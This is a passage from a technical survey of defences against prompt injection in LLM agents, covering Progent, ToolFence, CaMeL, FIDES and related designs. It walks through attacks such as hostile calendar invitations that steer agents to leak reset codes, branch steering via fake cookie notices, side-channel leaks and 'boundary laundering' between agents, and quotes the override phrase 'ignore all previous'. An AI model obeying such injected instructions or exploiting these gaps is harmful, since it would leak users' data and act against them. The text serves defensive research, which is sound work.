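The rule requires knowing the boss's address. In many tasks the agent finds such details as it works, so Progent lets the model revise the policy after a tool call. The model first decides whether the call could justify a change, without seeing what the tool returned. If it could, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy. An attacker who controls the result can influence this proposal, so Progent needs a check that doesn't depend on the model.

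Let *P* be the current policy and *A*(*P*) the set of all calls it allows. A call is in this set if no "forbid" rule applies to it and at least one "allow" rule does. The proposed policy *P′* is a narrowing if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

In words, every call that the new policy allows was already allowed. Any other change is an expansion. To classify a change, Progent turns the rules into logical formulas, because an argument can be any text and trying every possible call is impossible. It passes the formulas to Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that determines whether such formulas can be satisfied. For each tool, the solver checks whether any arguments exist that *P′* would allow and *P* would not. If none exist, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval.

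If the invitation misleads the model into adding the outside address to the list of recipients, the solver finds a call that the old policy would have blocked, and Progent classifies the change as an expansion. It does the same if the model replaces one permission with another, even though this doesn't make the policy longer. Permission to read GitLab issue 746 would also be an expansion, whether the comment recommending it was honest or hostile, so someone still has to decide which it was.

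Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, which means that the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals. This holds even if an attacker completely controls the model that proposes updates, but it doesn't ensure that the first policy was a good one. Suppose the model didn't know the boss's address and began by allowing mail to anyone. An update that restricts mail to the attacker's address narrows the policy, so Progent applies it without asking for approval. The guarantee still holds because the first policy already allowed mail to the attacker.

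Administrators can add fixed rules, which Progent checks before the model's. Shi and colleagues claim that the combined policy never allows more than the administrator's rules alone. This is too strong by their own definitions, because the model's policy decides any call that the administrator's rules don't mention. But the model can't permit a call that an administrator has explicitly forbidden. An administrator who wants to keep mail inside the company has to write a rule forbidding outside addresses, because leaving them out of the rules doesn't block them.

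### What Progent's results measure

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, and Shi and colleagues report that the agent remained about as good at its legitimate tasks. The agent and the policy writer both used the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and all the models in the study date from mid-2025 or earlier. Attack success without Progent also varies widely between models. For Claude Sonnet 4, it was only 6.8%, and Progent reduced it to 0.5%.

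Shi and colleagues measured the 1.0% attack success rate while approving every policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver could detect that a policy was growing, but nothing prevented it, so the figure does not measure the effect of the solver check. Attack success stayed low because GPT-4o usually wrote sensible policies, even after reading injected text. When the first policy stayed fixed for the whole task, attack success was 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules written before the agent had read anything untrusted.

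Rejecting every expansion gave a lower attack rate than accepting every one, and human review brought it to zero. But the study assumed that the reviewer would never grant unrestricted payments or approve a malicious recipient, and a busy person might do worse. The review workload seems manageable, since only 6% of proposed updates were expansions.

Shi and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at the policy writer, such as injected instructions to permit whatever the attack needed. These raised the success rate only slightly, again with every expansion approved. This is encouraging evidence about GPT-4o's judgement, but it does not guarantee security. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, 3.9% of attacks still succeeded, down from 70.3%. Most of these succeeded because the model had allowed attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

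Policies of this kind can't stop some attacks. AgentDojo includes two in which injected text leads the agent to book a different but genuine hotel. Shi and colleagues excluded them because they use only the permissions that the task needs. A user who asks the agent to choose a hotel has to let it book one, and a rule about tool calls can't ensure that it chooses well.

### Compiling the policy before reading anything else

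Progent's updates expose its policy writer to untrusted text. In *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a model compiles the policy before the agent starts work. This model reads only the user's request and a vetted record of each tool's parameters and effects. A tool description altered by an attacker may still mislead the agent, but it can't add permissions to the policy.

The compiled policy is a set of capabilities, each of which authorises one tool for a limited number of uses and specifies where its sensitive arguments must come from. Some arguments must have an exact value taken from the request or from a trusted record. Others must match a value that a named tool returned earlier in the session. The agent may choose the rest freely. For the schedule assistant, one capability could allow a single `email.write` to the boss's address in the company directory. The check would reject an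 email to any other address or a second email to the boss.

This precision matters because an attacker may not need a forbidden tool. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the agent has to be able to send money, and the attacker only needs to change the account number. ToolFence can require the number to come from the bill the user named, though this doesn't help if the attacker can edit the bill. When Li, Cao and Xiao tested Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time against the full system and 24.0% when it no longer checked the arguments.

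A policy compiled at the start will sometimes omit a step that the task needs. When a call falls outside the policy, ToolFence sends it to a second model, which can grant the missing capability. Without this second model, the agent completed 35.8% of its tasks under attack, which was less than the 40.1% it completed with no defence. With the full system, it completed 44.3%.

The second model makes the system usable but weakens the guarantee, because it judges calls proposed by an agent that has been reading untrusted text. On AgentDojo with Alibaba's Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced attack success from 21.2% to zero, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. It did much worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark that spreads an attack over many records so that the harmful step looks like a necessary part of the job. There, 29.4% of attacks succeeded, down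 from 76.3% without a defence. Li, Cao and Xiao attribute some of these failures to the second model granting overly broad permissions.

They also found a case in which isolating the compiler made no difference. The user gave the attacker's bank account as a new landlord's in the request itself. The payment passed every check because it went to the account the user had named, and a policy derived from the user's request will include the user's mistakes.

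### Permissions that follow trust

In *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) object to fixed permissions in general. An agent with permission to read email might use it to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links, depending on what it has just read. If a hostile message gives the agent false beliefs, there is no longer good reason to trust it, but its permissions stay the same. They call this the trust-authorisation mismatch.

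They support the objection with a proof that no program can examine an arbitrary agent in advance and determine whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. The proof uses an agent that simulates another program and deletes the system's files if that program finishes. A program that could always predict whether such an agent would delete the files could also determine whether any program finishes, which is known to be impossible. The proof is sound, but a monitor can wait for the agent to request the deletion and then refuse, so it doesn't have to predict what the agent will attempt. The email permission example is more persuasive because the harmful call and the useful one may be identical.

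Shi, Du and colleagues propose that a system should allow an action only if trust exceeds risk by a sufficient margin:

*T*(*B*, *I*) / *R*(*P*) ≥ *θ*

Here *T* is the trust placed in the agent's current beliefs *B* and intentions *I*, *R* is the risk of the permission *P* it wants to use, and *θ* is a threshold. Trust in the beliefs depends on where the information came from, how confident the model is and whether it gives consistent answers. Trust in the intentions depends on the tool and on what the tool may return. Risk is the highest of three scores, for confidentiality, irreversibility and how far the damage could spread. The system runs the action if the ratio of trust to risk is high, asks the user if it is in between and blocks the action if it is low.

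In one of their examples, hidden text in a web advertisement tells an agent to transfer money. They give the agent's beliefs a trust score of 0.09 and its intentions 0.3, with a risk of 1.0. The ratio of trust to risk is 0.027, far below the threshold of 1.5. The numbers are illustrative, not measured, and they don't illustrate the method very well. If neither trust score can exceed 1, the ratio for an action with a risk of 1.0 can never reach 1.5, so the same threshold would stop even a transfer the user had requested.

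A better choice of numbers could fix that, but the proposal has a deeper problem. If a permission depends on estimated trust, the estimator becomes part of the trusted computing base. An attacker who can make the model confidently wrong can raise the score and gain the permission. A worst-case model might raise the score without an attacker's help. Shi, Du and colleagues acknowledge that the field still needs measures of uncertainty that attackers can't fake. These will probably be hard to develop because, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, a probabilistic monitor that is right 99% of the time still leaves 1% for an attacker to find and exploit.

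Permissions can respond to what an agent has read without such an estimate. The two-state monitor restricted email after the agent had opened the calendar, using only a record of which tools had run. Estimates are also much less dangerous if they can only remove permissions, a restriction that Progent places on automatic updates. A low trust score could then suspend the schedule assistant's email, but an attacker who fooled the estimator would still be bound by the fixed policy and could not add an outside recipient.

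## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

ToolFence protects its policy by having a model write it before anything from outside arrives. The same idea can protect the choice of actions. In the designs described so far, the model that requests tool calls also reads the hostile invitation, and a monitor limits what that model can do afterwards. If the model that chooses the calls never reads the invitation, the invitation can't cause it to look for the reset code.

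Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns built on this idea and recommend combining them, because no single pattern is likely to cover every threat. Each pattern rules out some tasks to limit what hostile text can make the agent do, so none is meant to secure an agent that can take on any task.

| Pattern | What goes in | What is fixed in advance | What comes out | What hostile text can still change |
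|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The user's request | A list of permitted actions | One action from the list | The choice of action, but only if the text gets into the request |
| Plan-then-execute | The request, then tool results | A list of tool calls | The calls with their blanks filled in | Whatever the plan left blank |
| Map-reduce | One document for each isolated model | The question and the form of the answer | A yes, a number or a category | The answer about that document |
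| Dual model | The request for the planner, untrusted text for a quarantined model | The separation between the two models | Text that the planner handles by name only | The text behind the name |
| Code-then-execute | The request | A complete program | The program's results | Values in the program, and which of its branches runs |
| Context minimisation | The request, then results without the request | The point at which the software deletes the request | An answer based on the results | The query that the model made from the request |

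### Menus, plans and programs

With an action-selector, the model matches the user's request to an action from a list the developer has prepared. The results go to the user without passing back through the model. A customer-service chatbot might offer a link to the customer's last order, the page for changing a password and the page for changing payment details. An injection in the order data never reaches a model. The schedule assistant could work this way only if its developer had already prepared an action for emailing today's calendar to a contact, and no model could tidy up the entries before they were sent.

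Plan-then-execute lets the model read tool results, but only after it has committed to a list of calls. For the request to send today's schedule to the boss, John Doe, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give this plan:

```
calendar.read(today)
email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")
```

The program runs the first call and returns the calendar, including the hostile invitation, to the model, which reads it and fills in the blank. The invitation can't add a search for the reset code, because the program will run only the calls on the list. It also can't change the recipient, which the model wrote down before reading the calendar. But it can change the body of the message, so the boss might get a false schedule or what looks like the user's own request to approve a payment.

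The recipient is safe here only because the user named him. If the user asks the assistant to write to everyone attending the three o'clock meeting, the addresses must come from the calendar, and an outsider may be able to supply one. A plan can also consist of calls that are dangerous when hostile text determines their arguments. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only `find` and `mv`, the standard commands for locating and moving files. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

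Code-then-execute replaces the list with a program. For the schedule request, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use a three-line program that works like this:

```
entries = calendar.read(today)
schedule = ask_model("Lay these entries out clearly", entries)
email.write(schedule, "john.doe@company.com")
```

The second line calls a separate model that has no tools. The planner, which wrote the program, never sees the calendar. The hostile invitation has the same effect here as on the two-line plan, where the recipient stays fixed but the invitation can still alter the message through the model that formats it. However, a program can contain loops and conditions, so it could notify all of a user's regular collaborators about a holiday without the planner knowing in advance how many there are. The program also records where each value comes from, so software can check a value before it reaches a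 tool.

Map-reduce suits tasks that apply the same question to many documents. Suppose a user wants an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. The software gives each file to a separate model with no tools, which answers only whether the file is an invoice. The software gathers the matching files, and another model writes the email. Instructions in a hostile file can cause the model to mark it as an invoice, but its author could get the same result by submitting a real invoice. The protection works only if the answers are too narrow to carry instructions, so ordinary code has to check that each one is a yes or a no.

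Context minimisation protects against the person making the request. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to offer a large discount. The model first turns the message into a database query. The software then deletes the message, including the instruction, from the model's input before the model writes its reply from the database results.

### Passing text by name

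The dual-model pattern is the most important of the six because code-then-execute builds on it. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed it for a personal assistant that can read email and act on the user's behalf. The planner receives the user's request and has access to tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has none. Between them is a controller, an ordinary program that runs the tools, stores the results and gives each result a name. The schedule request would go through these steps:

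1. The controller passes the request to the planner.
2. The planner asks for `calendar.read(today)`, with the result stored as `$VAR1`.
3. The controller reads the calendar and tells the planner only that `$VAR1` is ready.
4. The planner asks the quarantined model to turn `$VAR1` into a readable schedule.
5. The controller replaces the name with the calendar entries, calls the quarantined model and stores its reply as `$VAR2`.
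6. The planner requests an email to the boss with `$VAR2` as the body.
7. The controller fills in the text and sends the message.

The invitation reaches the quarantined model at step 5 and may take it over completely. The hijacked model can then write anything in `$VAR2`, but it can't call a tool, and the planner never reads what it wrote.

Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few fixed categories, the controller can check that the reply is one of those categories and pass it to the planner. Free text must never go through, even as a summary, because a summary of a hostile email may repeat its instructions.

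Text can also do harm without any tool call. Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise some emails, and one of them is hostile. The quarantined model could put private data from the other emails into the address of a link and give the link a label the user will want to click. An image is worse, because the user's software may load it automatically, which sends the data to the attacker's server. The controller therefore has to restrict links and images to approved sites. Even then, the text might persuade the user to copy an encoded string into a web page. The pattern also doesn't protect a user who pastes hostile text into the request, because the planner trusts the whole request.

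Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. One programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner would undo the protection.

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a more basic weakness, which Willison (2025) acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner correctly calls the quarantined model to extract both. If an attacker has edited the notes, the quarantined model can return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then follows the planner's steps exactly but sends the document to the attacker.

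### CaMeL

The DeepMind team's answer was CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. It combines code-then-execute with checks on the data that passes through the program. Willison illustrates it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The planner sees the request but not the email, and writes a program along these lines:

```
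message = read_latest_email()
address = quarantined_model(
    "Extract Bob's address", message, reply_format=EmailAddress
)
send_email(to=address, subject="Reminder", body="We are meeting tomorrow.")
```

The `reply_format` setting requires the quarantined model's reply to be formatted as an email address. This blocks sentences, but an attacker's address would also pass the check.

CaMeL accepts only a restricted version of the Python programming language. Its own interpreter executes the program piece by piece, recording that `address` came from `message`, which came from the mailbox. Every value carries two kinds of tag, one listing its sources and the other listing who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they differ from the ticket that Hardy wanted the user to give his compiler. A program holds Hardy's ticket in order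 to act, while CaMeL's tags stay attached to the data and determine what a program may do with it. The general theory of such tags is older than language models, and systems such as FIDES also draw on it.

CaMeL's policies are short Python functions. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the tool's name, its arguments and their tags to the relevant policy. A policy for `send_email` might require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source. In the reminder example, the address comes from an email that anyone could have sent, so the call fails the check unless the address is already on a list of known contacts. If the call fails, CaMeL can ask the user to approve it.

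The schedule email passes this check because the planner took the boss's address from the request. A policy that lets mail go only to people already entitled to read its contents could block it. Nikolaou and colleagues give a calendar event as an example of private data whose permitted readers depend on the user and the people invited. Under such a policy, the boss could receive the schedule only if he was invited to every meeting on it or the user approved.

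The CaMeL paper acknowledges that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that people who receive too many approval requests will start accepting them all. Willison considers CaMeL the first credible defence against prompt injection that doesn't simply add more AI, but he is nervous about requiring users to think about security policies. He also notes that the quarantined model has the easier job, so a small model on the user's own machine could do it, which would keep the user's email private from the company that supplies the planner.

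### Ten applications and what attackers can still do

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worked through ten applications, starting each time with an unprotected design and adding restrictions. They were candid about the attacks that remain. The table gives one of the more restrictive designs for each application:

| Application | Design | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| File assistant | A quarantined model for each file, with answers from a fixed set | A hostile file can get itself moved or copied to the wrong place |
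| Database agent | Generated code analyses the data, and no model reads it | Data can leak through the analysis, and the user's question can contain an injection |
| Email and calendar assistant | Dual model | A drafted reply can contain hidden private data or an injection aimed at its recipient |
| Customer-service chatbot | Action-selector with a list of approved requests | A manipulated message can match the wrong request on the list |
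| Booking assistant | Dual model or code-then-execute | They name no remaining attack |
| Product recommender | Map-reduce over reviews, with fixed categories | A review can claim every good quality for its product |
| Résumé screener | Map-reduce for ranking, dual model for summaries | A résumé can raise its own rank or exaggerate the candidate's experience |
| Medication-leaflet chatbot | The model selects passages from the leaflet, and the user sees only those | A user can make it leave out relevant passages, such as warnings |
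| Medical-diagnosis chatbot | The model presents the diagnosis without seeing the patient's words | The patient's words can distort the summary of symptoms that the doctor or database receives |
| Software-engineering agent | Dual model, with outside code reduced to a strictly formatted description | An injection might survive the formatting |

In several of these designs, a hostile document can only cause the model to misrepresent that document. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this tolerable because an attacker could get much the same result by writing a favourable review or an impressive résumé. That argument is fair for rankings, and probably for the booking assistant too, since a hotel's description could still mislead the quarantined model that rates the hotel. It doesn't work for the email assistant, because the attacker's words are sent under the user's name to people who trust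 the user.

Strict formatting may still leave room for an attack, because a planner that reads even short pieces of free text is reading text that an attacker can write. One suggested rule for the software-engineering agent limits the names of functions in outside code to 30 characters. Willison, reviewing the patterns of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, wondered about a function called `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, which fits within the limit and refers to a command that deletes files.

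### Tasks that resist planning

An agent can't plan some tasks without first reading untrusted text. If a user asks it to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the planner has to read the email to know the steps, which exposes it to the text that the design was supposed to keep away from it.

More often, a task has a predictable outline but an unexpected result calls for another step. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that most of CaMeL's failures on legitimate tasks happened because the planner had committed to a program before seeing the data. An ordinary agent can try another tool when a search returns nothing useful, but CaMeL can do so only if the planner anticipated the problem. In several of their tests, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program that had called it continued as though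 the dates were correct. The researchers also had to document the format of every tool's output, because the planner has to write code for output it will never see.

These tests used AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which several agents work together on tasks in managing industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, was 13.4 points. Stronger models seem to anticipate more when they plan, but the loss is still considerable.

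Estimates of CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo vary too much for any single figure to mean much. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) puts it at 67%. In tests by Nikolaou and colleagues with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks. Another 22 failed because the planner's program didn't do what the user had asked, and the policies blocked 17 more although there was no attack. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks, compared with 59 for its own system, although none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. The set-ups differed, and a rival's adaptation may understate CaMeL's performance.

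The problem is hardest for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a planner nevertheless writes the whole program without seeing the screen. At each step, the program asks a quarantined model to describe the screen, checks the description against something the planner expected, such as a login page, and chooses a branch the planner has already written. These programs averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 calls and 3.7 branches for AgentDojo. Each run used only roughly half of what the planner had prepared.

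Without the defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 tasks whose results software could check. With the defence, it solved 31 of them at the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The claim that the system retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance is based on the five-attempt result, which assumes that something can recognise the successful attempt. A user would get closer to 28% from a single run.

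Writing every branch in advance also gives attackers a new target. Websites often show a cookie notice, so the planner routinely includes a step to find and close it. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The quarantined model returned the fake notice's location, the program clicked there as planned, and the browser went to a site the attacker chose. The researchers call this branch steering, because the attacker can't add a step but can influence which existing steps the program takes. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and consulting a second model, but attacks got past both defenses. Steering a program into a money transfer would be harder, because the attacker would have to get past several specific checks in a row.

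COBRA, the system described in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), constrains the values that a program uses as well as its steps. It enforces these constraints on web requests and MCP calls, so it doesn't yet cover applications that communicate in other ways. It is still an open question how a planner that can't see the screen should recover from an unexpected state.

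### Gaps in CaMeL's coverage

Tallam and Miller examine what a company would need before relying on CaMeL. Their first concern is that CaMeL trusts the user's request. An employee who pastes in text from a phishing message gives the attacker direct access to the planner. They propose screening requests for suspicious links and for phrases such as "ignore all previous". This seems a weak remedy, since they also report that filters for known attack patterns block fewer than 30% of new ones.

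CaMeL checks what goes into tools but not what the user reads. A document might contain a fake system message telling the reader to forward the file to an outside address. If a summary repeats the message, the user may obey it. Tallam and Miller suggest auditing every answer before the user sees it, which would add another component that can be fooled.

Their most technical objection concerns side channels, which are indirect signals that reveal information without passing it to a tool. They give this example:

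```
for i in range(secret): fetch("ping")
```

A program can leak a secret number by sending the same harmless request that many times. A check on the request's arguments finds nothing wrong, but whoever runs the server can count the requests. A planner could write a similar loop by accident, for instance by loading an outside web page once for every meeting in the calendar. A program can also leak information by stopping with an error or running longer only under certain conditions. Tallam and Miller recommend limiting such loops, treating errors as ordinary results and making sensitive operations always take the same time.

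The paper also raises two practical problems. It estimates that a task in which the quarantined model processes ten emails could take more than ten seconds, and a company with hundreds of tools would need hundreds of policies, many of them duplicated or inconsistent. The paper proposes relaxing the rules for reading harmless data while keeping full checks and stronger approval for irreversible actions. The evidence for these proposals is largely unpublished internal tests and results from other areas of security, so the paper is more useful as a list of gaps than as a set of solutions.

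### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each tool call against its policies just before the call runs, so a program may have done a lot of work by the time a call fails the check. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before it runs. It converts the program into a state machine whose states represent points in the program and whose transitions represent every possible next step. The machine can follow either branch of a condition. It can also repeat or leave a loop, which keeps the machine finite however many times the real loop might run. Each state records which tool is running, which tools have already run and whether any argument depends on untrusted data.

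A rule about recipients then takes this form:

**AG**(`call_send_direct_message` ⇒ `recipient_trusted`)

**AG** means "in every state on every path". The rule requires the recipient of every direct message the program sends to come from a trusted source. A model checker, a program that explores all the paths through a state machine, either confirms that the rule holds or returns a path that breaks it. CaMeLoT then sends the planner a description of that path and requests a corrected program. If a program takes Bob's address from other people's messages, CaMeLoT rejects it before any tool runs.

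CaMeLoT can also enforce rules that no check on a single call could express. An example from a company's security team is that every incident ticket must eventually be resolved or escalated:

**AG**(`create_ticket` ⇒ **AF**(`resolve` ∨ `escalate`))

**AF** means "at some point on every path", and ∨ means "or". A program that opens a ticket and then stops breaks this rule even though it makes no forbidden call.

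CaMeL's own checks are still necessary after the early check. Nikolaou and colleagues could reproduce 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses for AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts that become known only when the program runs, such as who can currently read a shared file. CaMeLoT may also reject a safe program, because it considers paths through loops that the real program would never take.

In a test of the new kinds of rule on seven deliberately unsafe programs for a security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The rules were chosen to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result is weak evidence of how often such rules matter in practice. A smaller set of four tests is more informative because the planner wrote the programs. In one, the user said that time was short and told the agent to skip the approval and disconnect a colleague's computer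 from the network, and the planner obeyed. CaMeLoT rejected the unsafe programs in all four tests, and CaMeL caught none. The faults came from the user's request and the planner, both of which CaMeL trusts. CaMeLoT reduces that trust, but only where somebody has written a rule.

### When one agent's data becomes another agent's request

Larger systems often have one agent that divides a task among other agents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a clear case of this with CaMeL.

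They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The coordinator directed two other agents, one that could query a database and one that could send Slack messages and email. All three used CaMeL, but without policies on data. The database contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The instruction didn't affect the programs of the database agent or the coordinator, because neither planner received the data. But the coordinator's program inserted the summary into a sentence asking the messaging agent to send it to Julie. The messaging agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request, so its planner received the injected instruction as trusted text and wrote a program that also sent the email.

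Willison warned in 2023 against feeding one model's output into another, and this is the same mistake made with whole agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues call it boundary laundering. They prove that every such hierarchy of agents is open to it for at least one user request if one of the tools returns untrusted data and users can ask for one tool's result to go to another agent.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into an instruction and a set of named values. The receiving planner reads the instruction but not the values, much as Willison's planner uses `$VAR1` without seeing its contents. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so a planner can't mistakenly pass that output as an instruction.

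On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. These are averages over five models, one of which, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack even without a defence. Every attack that got past CaMeL used boundary laundering, and an attacker who knew how the agents were connected would probably succeed more than 0.2% of the time.

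### The planner, the request and the interpreter

CaMeL's guarantee about which tools run, and in what order, holds even if an attacker completely controls the quarantined model. It depends on the user's request, the planner, the tool descriptions that the planner reads, and the interpreter. Restrictions on data also depend on the policies. This is better than trusting a model that reads the invitation, because the interpreter is ordinary software and the planner sees much less hostile text.

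The interpreter can't yet be fully trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues report two flaws that Garby, Gordon and Sands found in CaMeL. First, the interpreter can miss cases where untrusted data influences a value indirectly. Suppose a program sets the recipient to the boss, then changes it to a deputy if an email says the boss is away. If the email doesn't say so, the program skips the change, and the boss's address can keep its trusted tag even though the email determined which address was used. Second, CaMeL retries after a failure, and when the failure depends on a policy, repeated attempts can gradually reveal protected information. Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry, but it uses the same interpreter, so it has the first flaw.

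The design does not make the planner trustworthy. CaMeLoT, for example, treats any value written directly into the program as trusted, which is reasonable if the planner has read no hostile text and serves its user. A planner working against its user could write an attacker's address into the program, and a rule that requires a trusted recipient would accept it. The reset code would then be safe only if another rule limited who may read it.

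## Tracking where data came from and who may see it

A rule about who may read the reset code works only if software can identify the code's permitted readers wherever the code turns up. Information-flow control makes this possible by attaching labels to data, working out the labels of anything made from that data, and checking them before the agent acts on the data or sends it anywhere. CaMeL does this for the values in a program that the planner writes in advance. Labels can also work in the ordinary agent loop, where the model chooses each tool call after seeing the results of earlier ones.

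### Two labels and a rule for combining them

An integrity label records whether data came only from trusted sources. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. *SPA* (2026) traces integrity labels to Biba's older security model, which keeps unreliable data from influencing actions that need reliable inputs, and confidentiality labels to Bell and LaPadula's, also older, which keeps sensitive data from people without permission to read it.

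When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Write a label as (*i*, *S*), where *i* is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and *S* is the set of permitted readers. With ⊔ standing for "combined with", the rule is

(*i*₁, *S*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *S*₂) = (*i*, *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂),

where *i* is T only if *i*₁ and *i*₂ are both T. In words, one untrusted source makes the result untrusted, and a person may read the result only if they may read everything that went into it. Suppose the user's calendar has three entries today:

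| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Staff meeting | trusted | user, boss, Ana, Raj |
| Budget review | trusted | user, boss, Ana |
| Hostile invitation | untrusted | user, outsider |
| Schedule made from all three | untrusted | user |

Four people may read the first entry and three may read the second, so three people, including the boss, could read a schedule made from those two. Adding the outsider's invitation leaves the user as the only permitted reader. The invitation also makes the schedule untrusted, and under a strict reading of the labels, the user can't share it with anyone.

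### How FIDES checks a call

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that adds these labels to the agent loop. They start from a basic version, in which the schedule request goes through these steps:

1. The user's request and the developer's instructions enter the conversation with the label "trusted and public".
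2. The model requests `calendar.read(today)`. A wrapper around the calendar tool labels what the tool returns.
3. The program adds the entries to the conversation and combines the labels. The conversation is now untrusted, with the user as its only permitted reader.
4. The model requests `email.write`. The call and all its arguments inherit the conversation's label.
5. The program compares those labels with the policy for `email.write` and runs the tool only if they pass.

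Step 4 is deliberately conservative. Software can't reliably determine which part of a model's input produced a given output, so FIDES treats every part as having contributed. Similarly, a tool's result takes the combined label of the call, its arguments and all the stored data the tool may read. Any stored data the tool may write takes that label too.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls them "trusted action" and "permitted flow". Let ℓ be the label of a call and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ the labels of its arguments.

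- Trusted action: a consequential call may run only if ℓ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = (T, *S*), for any set of readers *S*.
- Permitted flow: a call that sends data labelled (*i*, *S*) to a set of recipients *R* may run only if *R* ⊆ *S*, whatever the value of *i*.

A designer decides which calls count as consequential. Sending money would, while reading a calendar usually wouldn't.

If the hostile invitation gets the model to find the reset code and try to email it to the outsider, either policy stops the email. Trusted action blocks it because the conversation contains the invitation. Permitted flow blocks it because the outsider isn't one of the code's permitted readers, and would block it even if the model had read nothing hostile.

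Each policy, used alone, allows some calls that the other would block. Under permitted flow, an injection can make the agent send a misleading message if the recipients may read everything in it. Under trusted action, private data can go to people outside the data's list of readers, but only when no untrusted text influenced the call. Costa and colleagues argue that the user probably intended such a disclosure. A designer can require both policies or, for tools such as email, accept a call that satisfies either.

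The basic version also blocks the legitimate email. The conversation is untrusted after step 3, and the boss isn't permitted to read the combined schedule, so the message to him fails both policies.

### Keeping the conversation clean

FIDES avoids this by hiding some results from the planner. Before a tool result enters the conversation, the program checks whether any field's label would make the conversation's label stricter. If so, it stores that field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The other fields stay visible, so the planner might see the times of today's meetings but only variable names in place of their descriptions. Willison's dual-model pattern instead hides every result behind a variable name.

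The schedule request then proceeds as in Willison's pattern. A quarantined model lays out the hidden entries, and the planner passes that model's answer to the email by name. Because the planner hasn't read the invitation, the call to send the email is labeled trusted even though the body is untrusted. A policy can then require a trusted call and a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted body. The boss gets his schedule, although the invitation may still have corrupted the text.

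This finer policy is looser than trusted action as defined above, which would also require the body to be trusted. It depends on someone deciding which of each tool's arguments an attacker could use to do harm.

### How much a yes or no can carry

Some tasks require the planner to learn something from untrusted text. In an example from Costa and colleagues, the user asks an agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner can't choose its next tool call without knowing whether any of the emails requests a meeting.

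FIDES lets the planner open a variable, but reading the full emails would make the conversation untrusted. It is safer for the planner to ask the quarantined model a question whose answer has a fixed form, such as "true" or "false". The software that runs the model restricts its output to that form, and the planner opens only this answer. If it is "true", the planner has the quarantined model extract the event details into another variable and passes them to the calendar without reading them.

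The answer is still untrusted but, as in map-reduce, too narrow to carry an instruction. FIDES therefore includes the data's type in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted free text. A choice among *N* options carries at most log₂ *N* bits, which is one bit for a yes or no and three for a choice among eight categories. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which describes a small programming language for agents, adds that the list of options must be fixed in advance, because the bound no longer holds if hostile text can alter the list.

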